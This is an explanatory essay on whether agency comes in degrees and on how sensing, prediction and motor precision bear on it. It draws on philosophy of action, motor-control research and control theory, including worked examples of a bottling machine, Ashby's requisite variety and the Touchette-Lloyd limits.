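# Agency as a matter of degree: how sensing, prediction and control of movement determine how much agency an agent has

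## What it means to say that agency comes in degrees

Agency is the capacity to bring about outcomes in line with one's goals by acting on the world. Most people would say that a stone has none, since it rolls when something pushes it and stops when something blocks its way. A thermostat detects a room's temperature and switches the heating on or off. A bacterium swims towards sugar. A cat stalks a bird across a lawn, freezes when the bird looks up, and springs at the spot where the bird is about to be. A person buys a train ticket for a wedding in June. The thermostat, the bacterium, the cat and the person all act on what they detect, but to very different extents.

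One way to explain the differences is that agency comes in degrees, and that the degree depends on three capacities: how much an agent senses, how accurately it predicts the effects of its movements, and how precisely it can make those movements. No single author put forward the claim in this form. Its parts come from the philosophy of action, control theory (the mathematics of steering machines and other systems), the science of movement, and biology. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar idea, "functional agency", which it also treats as a matter of degree. A system has functional agency if it can use information from its environment to act towards an objective, represent how actions lead to outcomes, and adapt when that relation changes. This definition does not include precision of movement, perhaps because most of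 the systems the paper considers are language models without limbs. The evidence for and against the three-part claim consists of philosophical arguments, theorems, simulated agents, laboratory experiments, the histories of people who have lost one of the capacities, and comparisons between species.

### Reaching for a cup

When someone reaches for a cup of water, their eyes, and receptors in their muscles and skin, supply information about where the cup and the hand are. The brain sends a command to the muscles. On the usual theory, a copy of that command also goes to a forward model, an internal mechanism that predicts the sensory results of a motor command, such as where the hand will be in a moment and what the fingers will feel when they touch the cup. As the arm moves, the signals from the eyes and skin change. The brain compares the new signals with the predicted ones and uses any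 mismatch to adjust the next command. This loop repeats until the fingers close on the cup. *Behavioral Motor Performance*, a review of research on human movement by Leib, Howard and colleagues (2024), cites a good deal of behavioural and neural evidence for forward models, but adds that direct proof is hard to get.

The loop needs prediction because responses lag behind sensory signals. Leib and colleagues put this lag at 50 milliseconds for the fastest stretch reflex and more than 500 for complex decisions. A hand moving at half a metre per second travels five centimetres in a tenth of a second, so a brain relying on signals that old would misjudge the hand's position by that distance. *Dysmetria and Errors in Predictions* describes how a controller relying on delayed signals would keep pushing the hand after it reached the target, because the signals would still place it short. The hand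 would overshoot, the controller would pull it back too far, and the hand would swing to and fro. The problem is worse for large animals, since nerve delays in locomotor reflexes range from about 10 milliseconds in a shrew to about 100 in an elephant.

Engineers distinguish feedback control, which uses sensed information about the current state, from open-loop control, which does not. A driver who watches the road uses feedback, while one who memorised the turns and drove with their eyes shut would be using open-loop control. Leib and colleagues describe an early experiment by the psychologist Woodworth in which the same people shifted from feedback to open-loop control as the pace rose. Woodworth had people move between two targets in time with a metronome. At a slow beat they made one large movement and then a small correction. At a fast beat the correction vanished, and their errors grew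 about as large as when their eyes were closed. They could still see during the fast trials, but the visual information came too late to use.

Open-loop control works well as long as nothing unexpected happens. The stock example of how it fails is the dung beetle. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig describe, in the *Intelligent Agents* chapter of their AI textbook, how the beetle digs a nest, lays its eggs and fetches a ball of dung to plug the entrance. If someone takes the ball away on the journey, the beetle still makes the movements of plugging the nest.

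But a movement can be accurate without feedback. During a saccade, the quick jump of the eyes from one point to another, the brain receives no feedback from vision or from the eye muscles, according to *Cerebellum, Predictions and Errors*. It still corrects for variation in its own commands, and the eyes land where they should. Prediction guides these corrections, as sensing does in a slow reach. This complicates the three-part claim, because the capacities can partly substitute for one another, and an agent's degree of agency may not be a simple sum of them.

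The balance between sensing and prediction also shifts within a single life. Babies begin to reach for things at around four months, in the dark as well as in the light. They watch their hands and correct the path as they go. According to *A neural network model for development of reaching and pointing*, after seven months they can reach successfully without seeing the hand as it moves, and their movements become smoother and more predictive.

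### Units for the three capacities

Sensing means taking in information about the body and its surroundings, which is naturally measured in bits. One bit is the information needed to settle a question with two equally likely answers. A thermostat whose sensor registers only "too cold" or "warm enough" takes in at most one bit per reading. A sensor that can distinguish sixteen equally likely temperatures takes in four bits per reading, because four yes-or-no questions are enough to identify one of sixteen possibilities.

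The other way to measure sensing is by the error that remains after a reading. This is usually expressed as a variance, the average squared distance of a set of values from their mean. If darts land alternately one centimetre to the left and right of a line, their variance is 1 square centimetre; if they land five centimetres to either side, it is 25. The remaining variance is closely connected to the number of bits a reading supplies. Suppose a room's temperature has a variance of 16 (typically about four degrees from the average), and reading the thermometer reduces the uncertainty to a variance of 1. If both distributions are bell-shaped, the reading supplies ½ log₂(16/1) = 2 bits.

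Predictive accuracy is how closely an agent's expectations of its movements' effects match the actual effects. It is measured in the same unit as the outcome. For example, when someone lifts an empty milk carton believing it is full, their arm flies up because they overestimated its weight, and that error can be measured in grams. For predictions that extend further ahead, one can also count how many steps pass before the errors become too large to plan by.

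Motor precision is how closely the movement made matches the movement commanded. It too can be measured by variance, in this case the variance of a hand's end points over many attempts. Another measure, in bits, comes from Fitts, who had people tap a stylus back and forth between two targets as fast as they could. If the targets have width w and lie a distance A apart, the difficulty of the movement is log₂(2A/w). Targets two centimetres wide and sixteen centimetres apart give 4 bits, and narrowing them to one centimetre gives 5. The time people took increased roughly linearly with this number.

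A measure of motor precision means little without the speed of the movement, because random variation in a muscle's output grows with the size of the command, so faster movements scatter more. Leib and colleagues mention professional long jumpers who hit the take-off board to within about 4 centimetres while running at around 10 metres per second, which is harder than placing a foot that precisely at a stroll. Precision is also difficult to isolate. Experimenters can see where a hand went but cannot read the command from a person's brain, so they usually measure the distance from the target, which combines several kinds of error. A player whose darts always land three centimetres to the left of the target has no scatter, but may have misjudged where the board is (sensing) or what the throw would do (prediction).

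Mutual information is the number of bits that knowing one variable gives about another. In symbols, I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), where H(X) is the uncertainty about X in bits and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty left once Y is known. Suppose a light switch is equally likely to be up or down. If the lamp is always on when the switch is up and off when it is down, knowing the switch's position gives one bit about the lamp. It gives none if the wiring is dead, and about 0.53 bits if the lamp does the opposite one time in ten. *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence* (2026) uses this quantity to measure agents. It divides the mutual information between an agent's internal state and action, taken together, and the next state by the summed uncertainty of all these variables.

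Mutual information is a useful measure of an agent's influence on the world, but it doesn't measure whether the agent achieves its goals. Someone who flips a light switch at random, for no reason, transmits a full bit to the lamp, but a person who wants the light on and keeps it on all evening transmits nothing, because neither the switch nor the lamp changes.

### Goals and control

A goal here means a state of the world that a system's behaviour tends to bring about or maintain despite disturbances. If someone opens a window on a cold day, a thermostat keeps the room near 20 degrees by leaving the heating on for longer. A rolling stone doesn't compensate for disturbances in this way, so it stops when it meets a plank laid across its path.

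This definition is broad enough to include a marble in a bowl, which returns to the bottom after every nudge, though nobody thinks it is trying to. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that an observer can describe any system with outputs as if it had a goal, including a broken thermostat with its output stuck at 20 degrees or a rock rolling downhill. They argue that excluding such trivial cases requires a further principle, and that the choice of principle is arbitrary. Calling the choice arbitrary seems too strong, because how many different disturbances a system can overcome, and whether it uses information about them to do so, are both relevant to agency. The marble uses no such information, since gravity and the shape of the bowl return it to the bottom without any sensing.

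Control is reliably bringing a part of the world to a chosen state, and holding it there, across varied circumstances. The variation matters most because an agent can succeed once by luck. In *The Shape of Agency*, Shepherd (2021) describes Frankie, a baseball player who usually strikes out. Frankie resolves to hit a home run, shuts his eyes, swings, and hits one. He did what he intended to do but had almost no control over it, because he would almost certainly have missed if the ball had come in slightly faster or an inch lower. Shepherd therefore measures control by how often an agent reaches a fixed goal across a chosen set of circumstances. The set must be large enough that further cases would hardly change the result, and whoever chooses it must state what varies and what stays fixed.

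Control comes in degrees, but a single number can't capture it. Shepherd's darts player, Bill, hits the bullseye on 11 throws out of 100, lands within an inch of it on 46 and within five inches on 82. All of these figures may change if he is tired or in a noisy pub. Shepherd advises against averaging over every situation, because the average would hide the reasons for the differences. Control looks "more like a multi-dimensional histogram than a single number", so some questions about who has more control have no clear answer. Much the same must hold for agency, since a cat is better than most people at controlling where a mouse ends up but far worse at getting to a wedding in June.

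Success rates also let us test the claim that agency depends on sensing, prediction and precision. The claim would be true by definition if agency were just the sum of the three. As a claim about causes, it implies that Frankie should hit more home runs with his eyes open, with a better idea of where a given swing will send the bat, and with a swing that goes where he means it to go. We would need evidence to learn how much each improvement helps, and whether any one of them helps without the others.

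### Being an agent, having more agency, and feeling in control

Whether something is an agent is a separate question from how much agency it has. Russell and Norvig define an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators, such as a person's hands and legs or a robot's motors. Almost everything with an input and an output meets this definition. They admit that a pocket calculator would qualify, and say that the notion is "a tool for analyzing systems" and does not divide the world into agents and non-agents. In *Agents Situated in Environments*, Poole and Mackworth's textbook counts an equally wide range of things as agents, from thermostats to society.

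Others draw the line higher. Miehling and colleagues exclude the thermostat because it cannot adapt if the link between heating and temperature changes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* presents the standard view in philosophy, which is that agency is the capacity for intentional action, usually understood as action caused by beliefs, desires and intentions. This view excludes bacteria as well as thermostats. The same entry also describes a "minimal agency" that includes bacteria, because they regulate their interactions with their surroundings and keep themselves alive, but excludes every existing machine. Shepherd thinks engineers and biologists rightly speak of control in systems that are not agents, but that an agent's control also requires a mental state that sets out a plan.

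Philosophers dispute whether any such line marks a difference of kind, but we can compare amounts of agency without settling that, just as people who disagree about who counts as bald can still count hairs. Russell and Norvig describe a sphex wasp that drags a caterpillar to its burrow, goes in to check the burrow, and comes out to fetch the caterpillar. If an entomologist moves the caterpillar a few inches during the check, the wasp drags it back and checks again, even after dozens of repetitions. The wasp never learns that the plan is failing. But unlike their dung beetle, it responds to where its load is, so whatever one calls the two animals, the wasp copes with a disturbance that defeats the beetle.

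It is also hard to tell how much agency an agent has from its behaviour alone. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) argues that a brain's capacity for agency does not shrink just because a constraint stops the body from doing what the brain intends. Shepherd's method easily handles the case of someone tied to a chair, whose success rate is close to zero across circumstances that include the rope but unchanged across those that do not. Permanent paralysis is harder, because the arm no longer moves in any circumstances. If agency is a capacity to act on the world, the paralysed person has lost some of it, even if their perception and foresight are intact.

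Psychologists call the feeling of causing an outcome oneself the sense of agency. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science sets out a leading explanation, that the feeling arises when the sensations that follow a movement match the predicted ones. Feeling in control is different from having control, and a person can have the feeling alone. For example, a passenger who presses the "close door" button in a lift just as the doors were about to close anyway may feel responsible for closing them, even if the button isn't connected to anything.

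## Philosophical arguments: a difference of degree or of kind

The philosophical case for treating agency as a matter of degree is short:

1. The capacities that make something an agent, such as sensing, prediction and precise movement, vary continuously.
2. No point on any of these scales looks like a natural place for agency to begin.
3. So agency varies by degrees too.

The second premise is appealing mainly because of examples that involve a series of small changes. Suppose an engineer gives a basic thermostat a finer sensor, then a sensor for the weather outside, then a record of how fast the room cools at night, and finally a motor that closes the curtains. The machine ends up much more capable, but it would be strange to say that it became an agent when she connected the motor.

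### From graded ingredients to graded agency

The first premise can't support the conclusion by itself, because something can depend on graded ingredients and still be all-or-nothing. The depths of a key's cuts vary continuously, but the key either turns a particular lock or doesn't, because the lock sets a threshold. The argument therefore needs the second premise, which amounts to saying that no further fact sorts combinations of capacities into those that make an agent and those that don't. Philosophers who regard agency as a difference of kind think they have found such a fact.

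Even if they are wrong, the second premise shows at most that the boundary of agency is blurred, which doesn't mean that agency comes in degrees. A padded stool with a back four inches high is a borderline chair, but we don't think of an armchair as more of a chair than a dining chair. If agency comes in degrees, clear cases must differ too, so it must make sense to say that a person has more agency than a cat, although both are plainly agents.

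A more direct argument is that if agency is the capacity to bring about outcomes in line with one's goals, it comes in degrees for the same reason that the ability to swim does. One person can swim two lengths of a calm pool, while another can cross an estuary in winter. A critic can reply that this takes goals for granted. Before we compare how well things achieve their goals, we need to know which things have goals, and what makes a movement something they did rather than something that happened to them.

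### Accounts that make agency graded

In the best-known graded account, a thing has goals to the extent that attributing goals to it predicts its behaviour. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, distinguishes three ways of predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, one uses its composition and the laws of physics, as when a cook predicts what will happen to a pot left on the burner. From the design stance, one assumes that it will work as its maker intended, which is how people know when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. From the intentional stance, one treats it as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predicts that it will act to further its goals. In Dennett's view, anything whose behaviour is "reliably and voluminously" predictable from the intentional stance is a believer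 in the fullest sense.

The intentional stance yields more predictions about some systems than others, which allows for degrees. It yields one about a thermostat, that it will turn off the boiler once it believes the room is warm. It yields a few about a clam, which keeps its shell shut until it is convinced that the danger has passed, and an enormous number about a person. Sensing matters too, because Dennett's rule is to credit a system with every relevant truth that its experience has made available. He sees no point between thermostats and people at which real belief begins. A simple thermostat has so little contact with the world that an engineer could give it a different job without changing anything inside it, whereas a system with richer senses would detect the change.

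But the strategy works for too many things. Dennett cites an electrician who protected a pump by reasoning that lightning wants the best way to ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking the second-best. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes a "unity condition" that would help. An animal seeks food in many ways, in response to many sensory inputs, and no single chemical explanation covers them all. In each case, though, the animal wants food and does what it thinks will provide it. A thermostat would presumably fail this test, since one mechanical explanation covers every movement of its switch. But the test seems to allow for degrees, because animals differ in how many ways they can get food.

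Realists object that agency depends on what happens inside a system, however convenient it is to describe the system as an agent. Horibe and Suzuki (2025), in *Agency at the Interface*, give the example of Braitenberg vehicles, simple machines whose apparent goals come from the observer's interpretation, not from any internal model. They still describe a spectrum of agency, but they base it on the system's own dynamics, particularly whether the system generates an expected state and corrects itself when the actual state differs. Bacteria, for instance, normally swim towards sugar but swim away from it at concentrations that would harm them.

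MacDermott, Fox and colleagues look for features that an experimenter could test. Their example is Mr Jones, who waters his lawn with a sprinkler. He has freedom, because he can choose whether to turn the sprinkler on, and influence, because his choice affects how green the grass is. Most importantly, he adapts. If someone replaced his lawn with grass that needs less water, he would water it less, which is evidence that he waters it to make it green. The dung beetle that goes through the motions of plugging its nest without any dung does not adapt in this way, at least within its own lifetime.

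All three features come in degrees. A thermostat can control only the heater's output, while a person can do and say many different things. Adaptation can vary in speed, effectiveness, how many changes to the environment the agent can cope with, and how many different goals it could serve. MacDermott and colleagues add coherence (how consistently an agent pursues the same goal across its decisions) and self-preservation, which makes eight dimensions. They also mention two possible additions, separation from the environment and how much an agent perceives.

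The steps needn't be small. MacDermott and colleagues cite another of Dennett's distinctions, between agents that adapt by evolution, by experience, by planning and by learning from others. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's ladder of algorithms, which takes its inspiration from Dennett, has six rungs:

1. Do what worked for your ancestors, as when a newly hatched turtle heads for the bright horizon over the sea.
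2. Do what has worked for you.
3. Do what has worked for others like you in similar situations.
4. Imagine several plans and do what worked best in imagination.
5. Learn from experience how to think, including how many plans to consider and for how long.
6. Pick up ways of thinking from other people, or by imagining how they would turn out.

Each higher rung of the ladder requires more computation and works in a wider range of situations. Sensing is enough for the bottom rung, while the fourth requires predicting the effects of one's actions. The ladder doesn't include precision of movement. It also undermines the choice between degree and kind, since its rungs are in order but each is a different kind of algorithm, with nothing halfway between copying a neighbour and imagining a plan. An agent doesn't stay on one rung either. Someone who had to think about brushing their teeth the first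 few times soon does it automatically.

### A graded account on which blindfolds increase agency

Babcock and McShea, in *Agency as Internal Control*, instead measure agency by guidance from within. They start from goal-directed behaviour, which they explain by a larger "field" that guides a smaller thing inside it. A dung beetle rolling its ball away from the dung pile, for example, steers by the polarised light of the sky. It gets back on course after a knock and finds its way from many starting points. When a rip current carries a swimmer out to sea, an outside field sets her direction. If she instead swims out to escape noisy children, she is following her own wants, which they describe as large-scale neural fields that direct the smaller motor centres within them.

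A thing's degree of agency then depends on how many such levels it contains and how many of these hierarchies run side by side. A rock has no significant internal levels, so its agency is negligible, while a bacterium has a few. A beetle has more, with separate systems for steering by light, getting round obstacles and following smells, and a person has more still. A hurricane also has a little agency, because its rotation shapes the eye and the eye wall.

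Babcock and McShea's account contradicts the claim that an agent's agency grows with how much it senses. When experimenters fitted dung beetles with shields that hid the sky, the beetles could no longer find their way from the pile. Babcock and McShea say such a beetle has more agency than before, because nothing outside it sets its course. They say the same of a bacterium with no trail of food to follow, which wanders freely and eventually starves. They count this in the account's favor because it implies that agency, like many biological properties, benefits an organism most in moderation.

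Babcock and McShea seem to be measuring independence from the environment rather than agency. The shielded beetle is still trying to get away from the pile, in whatever sense beetles can try, and it now fails. If agency is a matter of achieving one's goals, the shield has reduced the beetle's agency. Babcock and McShea also call the link between internal hierarchy and agency heuristic, since deep nesting makes a high degree of control possible, even likely, but doesn't guarantee it.

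### Accounts that draw a line

The standard theory, which traces intentional actions to the agent's beliefs, desires and intentions, suggests a possible difference of kind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, these mental states must cause the action in the right way. The philosopher Donald Davidson gives an example of the wrong way. A climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and intends to loosen his grip. The intention unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His intention caused what he wanted, but he didn't let go intentionally. A stronger desire or a steadier view of the rope wouldn't make the loosening an action.

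Philosophers have struggled to say what the right way is, and the entry describes this as the theory's most serious and persistent problem. One natural suggestion is that the movement must respond to changes in the circumstances. If the climber had let go deliberately, he would probably have held on had the other man found a foothold, whereas the slip would have happened anyway. A movement can respond to many such changes or to few, so on this view agency could be a matter of degree. Another problem arises if beliefs and desires require language, as Davidson thought they did, because then the cat stalking a bird would no more count as an agent than a stone does. The theory's defenders can avoid this result by saying that it covers only intentional agency, which is one central kind, and leaves room for simpler kinds.

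Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), in *Defining Agency*, put the line much lower. They argue that a system is an agent if and only if it meets three conditions:

- Individuality: it defines itself as something distinct from its surroundings, and doesn't need an observer to draw the boundary.
- Asymmetry: it is an active source of its interaction with the environment.
- Normativity: it regulates that interaction by norms of its own, so that it can succeed or fail.

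Gas in a container fails all three conditions, since only the container holds it together. A cell that takes in water by passive osmosis is an individual, but it isn't the active party. The tremors of someone with Parkinson's disease come from the person's own body but serve no norm. A kitten benefits when its mother warms it, but the mother is the active party. A bacterium that uses its own metabolism to swim towards food meets all three conditions.

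To explain asymmetry, Barandiaran and colleagues compare a diver with someone who falls off a cliff. After the first split second the two fall in almost the same way, and a statistical measure of influence would hardly distinguish them. The dive is an action because the diver changed the conditions of her interaction with the world by jumping, and then let gravity take over. Similarly, a gliding bird makes small wing movements to exploit the wind. So an agent doesn't have to control every moment of what happens to it. In their examples, Barandiaran and colleagues mark each condition for agency as simply met or not met, but they also accept that normativity can be stronger or weaker, so at least one of their conditions is a matter of degree.

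López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, test what agency needs by removing relations from a formal model of a cell-like system. The full system makes and maintains its own working parts, and it turns external signals into internal signals and those into responses. Without the chain from signal to response, the system still produces what it needs to keep going, and they call it autonomous. But it can't adjust how it interacts with its environment, so in their view it isn't fully an agent.

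López-Díaz and Gershenson say that agency begins when a system acts in light of possible futures, using an internal organisation that it produces and maintains itself. This excludes the thermostat, because someone else chose its sensor, switch and target. On their account, a system needs some sensing and some anticipation to have any agency at all.

López-Díaz and Gershenson also deny that their models form a scale from less to more agency. One model ranks above another only if it keeps all the other's relations and has some of its own. If each keeps relations that the other lacks, neither ranks higher. They say that adding more parts or levels doesn't automatically add agency, which is hard to reconcile with Babcock and McShea's rule. But they still propose a quantity, the "anticipatory modulation index". An experimenter predicts a system's actions from its present stimuli, surroundings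 and history, then predicts them again using knowledge of the internal states that encode possible futures as well. The index is the amount by which the second prediction improves on the first. Systems can therefore score higher or lower on it, although López-Díaz and Gershenson insist that no single measure is sufficient.

### A threshold with degrees above it

Something might have to meet a condition to be an agent at all, and then have more or less agency depending on its capacities, just as a fire is either lit or not but can be small or large. Leonard Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* defends a view of this sort. His threshold is minimal goal-directedness, which is close to having a goal in the broad sense that covers thermostats. A robot that chose its movements at random could start moving and knock over furniture by itself, but it wouldn't be an agent, because nothing it did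 would serve a purpose.

The compromise doesn't settle where the threshold is. Dung's threshold includes every living thing and many machines. López-Díaz and Gershenson's requires a system that maintains itself, and the standard theory's requires beliefs and desires. The choice makes no difference to some comparisons, such as between a person and a cat, since both are above most of these thresholds, but it matters for the engineer with the thermostat. If agency requires goals that nobody else has assigned, her improvements gave the thermostat more control over the room but no agency.

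The claim that degree of agency depends on sensing, prediction and precision should therefore be limited to things that are already agents. This limit weakens the claim little, because the claim was never meant to explain where goals come from. Under this limit, a better sensor is evidence of more agency only in something that has already met the threshold for being an agent.

### One scale or several

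Saying that agency comes in degrees suggests a single scale, like temperature. Dung thinks there are five:

- Goal-directedness. Above the minimum, an agent represents how valuable an outcome is and which actions lead to it, instead of repeating what has paid off before. Experimenters test for this by making a reward worthless and seeing whether an animal stops working for it.
- Autonomy. An agent has more of this if it starts acting without a prompt, and if its behaviour comes from learning rather than from its designer or its genes.
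- Efficacy. This is the ability to affect the world without someone else's help. It is low if a human has to supervise and correct the agent, and absent if a human has to carry out every action for it, which is why Dung thinks that locked-in syndrome diminishes agency.
- Planning. An agent scores higher the further ahead it can plan. It must also have learned that some outcomes are worth having only because they lead to others.
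- Intentionality. This is acting for reasons, for which Dung thinks it is enough to have beliefs and be able to reflect on one's reasons and revise them.

Dung says it doesn't always make sense to ask which of two systems has more agency. In his view, one system has more agency than another if it is at least equal on every dimension of agency and higher on some. If each system is higher on some dimension, neither has more agency.

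Two invented agents show how this can happen. Mole is a robot that weeds a field. It switches itself on at dawn, learns the layout of the field and needs no supervision, but it never thinks further ahead than the next row. Adviser is a program that plans a farm's planting ten years ahead. It starts only when the farmer asks it to, and the farmer has to do all the digging. Suppose we score them from 0 to 4:

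| Dimension | Mole | Adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | 2 | 2 |
| Autonomy | 4 | 1 |
| Efficacy | 4 | 0 |
| Planning | 1 | 4 |
| Intentionality | 0 | 0 |

Mole scores higher on autonomy and efficacy, and Adviser scores higher on planning, so neither has more agency by Dung's rule. If we added up the scores, Mole would lead by 11 to 7. But if planning counted three times as much as any other score, Adviser would lead by 15 to 13. We can't determine the right weights from facts about the two machines. Some comparisons do have an answer, though. If an engineer raised Mole's planning score to 2, the new Mole would have more agency than the old one. If she raised it to 4, the new Mole would also have more agency than Adviser.

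The more dimensions an account of agency has, the fewer pairs of agents it can rank. If scores on k dimensions were independent and never tied, the chance that one of two randomly chosen agents scored higher on all of them would be 2 × (1/2)^k. That is one in four for three dimensions, one in sixteen for Dung's five, and one in 128 for the eight that MacDermott and colleagues list. In practice, abilities tend to go together, so the chance is higher. MacDermott and colleagues rank a human above a fish and a fish above a thermostat, but they point out that AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, is more coherent than a human and has far fewer degrees of freedom.

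Differences in sensing, prediction and precision don't always add up to a difference in overall agency. Someone with sharp eyes and shaky hands has neither more nor less agency overall than someone short-sighted with steady hands. "More agency" has a clear meaning in two cases: when one agent is better in every respect, and when we specify the task and circumstances, as in Shepherd's measure of control.

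Dung's five dimensions of agency include neither sensing nor precision of movement. Efficacy, one of the five, concerns whether an agent needs help, not how accurately it moves. The two accounts needn't conflict, because Dung's dimensions describe what agency consists of, while sensing, prediction and control of movement could be among its causes. For example, better vision might let a robot work without supervision, which would raise its efficacy.

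MacDermott and colleagues suggest that influence, adaptation, coherence and other factors might each put an upper limit on how goal-directed a system can be. If sensing, prediction and precision worked like that, the weakest would determine how much agency an agent has. Someone wearing boxing gloves can't thread a needle, for example, however well they see and predict. But prediction can make up for missing feedback, as it does in a saccade. We can't learn how often, or how far, one capacity can substitute for another just by analysing the concept of agency.

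## What control theory proves about sensing and movement

In simple mathematical models, we can change sensing, prediction or motor precision while holding the other two fixed, and so work out how far each can make up for the others. The tasks are much simpler than stalking a bird, but they have exact answers.

### Moving a nozzle over a bottle

Suppose a bottling machine has to move a nozzle over each bottle before filling it. The bottles stop to the left or right of a fixed mark, and their distance from it has a variance S of 100 square millimetres, so they are typically about 10 millimetres off. A camera locates the bottle, a controller issues a command, and a motor moves the nozzle once.

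The camera's readings contain noise with a variance of 25. An unusually large reading is probably partly noise, so the best estimate of the bottle's position is smaller than the reading. The controller should multiply each reading by 100/(100 + 25), which turns a reading of 15 millimetres into an estimate of 12. The estimate's error has a variance P of (100 × 25)/(100 + 25) = 20.

The controller also has to predict how far each command will move the nozzle. Let r be the actual effect of a command divided by the predicted effect. If r is 0.8, a command predicted to move the nozzle 10 millimetres moves it only 8. The motor also adds its own random noise, with a variance W of 4.

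The bottle's position is the estimate plus the estimate's error. These two are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to S, and the estimates must have a variance of S − P = 80. The nozzle travels r times the estimated distance, so it misses by 1 − r times the estimate, plus the estimate's error, plus the motor noise. The variance of the miss is therefore

P + (1 − r)²(S − P) + W = 20 + 0.04 × 80 + 4 = 27.2.

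If all the errors are bell-shaped, we can also work out how often the nozzle stops within 10 millimetres of the bottle's centre:

| Machine | Variance of the miss | Within 10 mm |
|---|---|---|
| Nozzle stays at the mark | 100 | 68% |
| Machine as described | 27.2 | 94% |
| Camera noise halved | 13.6 | 99% |
| Prediction error halved (r = 0.9) | 24.8 | 96% |
| Motor noise halved | 24.2 | 96% |
| Motor wired backwards (r = −1) | 344 | 41% |

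("Halving" noise here means halving its typical size, which divides its variance by four.)

Halving the camera noise helps most only because the camera was the largest source of error. If W were 64 instead of 4, halving the motor noise would reduce the variance from 87.2 to 39.2, while halving the camera noise would reduce it only to about 73.6. So the model gives no general ranking of the three capacities, but it does show that they can't fully replace one another. With this camera, even perfect prediction and a perfect motor would leave a variance of 20.

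The benefit of better sensing also depends on how well the machine predicts, and vice versa. Compared with leaving the nozzle at the mark, the machine reduces the variance by r(2 − r)(S − P) − W. The term r(2 − r), which depends on prediction, multiplies S − P, which depends on sensing. A better camera therefore reduces the variance more when the machine predicts well, and doesn't reduce it at all if the commands have no effect (r = 0).

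Better sensing also makes wrong predictions more harmful. Halving the camera noise raises the variance added by the prediction error, (1 − r)²(S − P), from 3.2 to about 3.8, because the controller acts on larger estimates. That increase is small compared with the benefit here. But if r is negative or greater than 2, better sensing makes the overall result worse. With the motor wired backwards, a perfect camera would increase the variance from 344 to 404. Similarly, a novice sailor who pushes the tiller the wrong way goes further off course by responding to every small change in the compass reading.

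If the machine can look again and make another movement, sensing can make up for much of the prediction error. Suppose the camera is perfect and r is still 0.8. Each movement leaves a fifth of the previous miss plus new motor noise, so the variance falls from 100 to 8, then to 4.32, and eventually to about 4.17. A machine with perfect predictions would reach 4 in one movement, and neither machine could get below 4 without a more precise motor.

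### Having enough responses

The nozzle can move any distance, but many agents have only a few responses to choose from. In 1956 the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby described a game that shows why this matters. In the version in *Ashby Ch 11*, a rewrite of his chapter, a player called D picks a row of a table. A second player, R, sees the row and picks a column, and the entry where they meet is the outcome. Suppose the outcomes are colours:

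| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | red | blue | green |
| Row 2 | green | red | blue |
| Row 3 | blue | green | red |

R can always make the outcome red by answering row 1 with the left column, row 2 with the middle one and row 3 with the right one. If R may use only the left and middle columns, D can prevent red by picking row 3. With those two columns, R can limit the outcomes to two colours, but not to one. With only one column, R can't prevent any of the three colours.

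Ashby's law of requisite variety generalises this. If different disturbances always lead to different outcomes when the response is the same, the number of different outcomes is at least the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses. Measured in bits, the variety of the outcomes is at least the variety of the disturbances minus the variety of the responses.

Sensing and precise movement both affect how many responses an agent can use. If R couldn't tell row 1 from row 2, it would have to answer both with the same column, producing two different outcomes. A nozzle that can travel 160 millimetres but may stop up to 10 millimetres from its target has eight targets whose error ranges don't overlap, or 3 bits of variety. Halving the largest error would give it sixteen, or 4 bits.

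The condition about the columns matters because some disturbances go away without any response, as when a marble settles back in its bowl. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, an article on the Principia Cybernetica website, gives the example of a bacterium that can only increase or decrease its rate of random movement. These two actions are normally enough for it to find food and avoid poisons in a complex environment. An agent can therefore manage with little variety if its surroundings counteract some of the disturbances.

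### What a bit of sensing is worth

Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000), proved a related limit on sensing. They measured control by how much it reduces a system's entropy, which is another name for the uncertainty H(X). According to their theorem,

entropy removed using feedback ≤ the most that open-loop control could remove + I(X;C),

where I(X;C) is the mutual information between the system's state and the controller's. One bit of sensing therefore adds at most one bit to the limit on what an agent can achieve without sensing.

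Their example is a system with two states and a controller that can either leave the state alone or switch it, like a lamp with a push-button. Suppose the lamp is equally likely to be on or off. Pressing the button without seeing the lamp doesn't help, because the lamp is still equally likely to be on or off afterwards. Someone who can see it can make sure it ends up off, which removes one bit of entropy. If they mistake on for off, or off for on, one time in ten, they get about 0.53 bits of information and can remove only that much entropy.

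But if the lamp also had a separate "off" button, nobody would need to look at the lamp to turn it off. The value of sensing depends on which actions are available. *When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling*, a guide to the theorem, makes the same point by comparing earplugs, which reduce noise without detecting it, with noise-cancelling headphones, which detect the incoming sound and produce an inverted copy.

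The proof in Touchette and Lloyd's *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* (2004) treats a feedback controller as a collection of open-loop controllers, one for each possible reading. On average, a reading reduces the controller's uncertainty about the system from H(X) to H(X) − I(X;C). After the reading, the controller can't remove more entropy than the best open-loop controller could. The open-loop maximum has to cover every possible starting situation, because a reading may leave the controller in one where acting without further information works unusually well.

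In the bottling machine, sensing limits how many bits the machine can remove, and prediction and precision of movement determine how close it comes to that limit. Its camera supplies ½ log₂(1 + 100/25), or about 1.16 bits. With perfect prediction and no motor noise, the machine would reduce the variance from 100 to 20, which removes all 1.16 bits. Touchette and Lloyd analyse a controller of this kind and show that it would not reach the limit if it treated its readings as exact. In the bottling machine, this would leave a variance of 25 and remove only 1 bit. The machine with r = 0.8 and motor noise removes about 0.94 bits, while the one with its motor wired backwards adds 0.89 bits.

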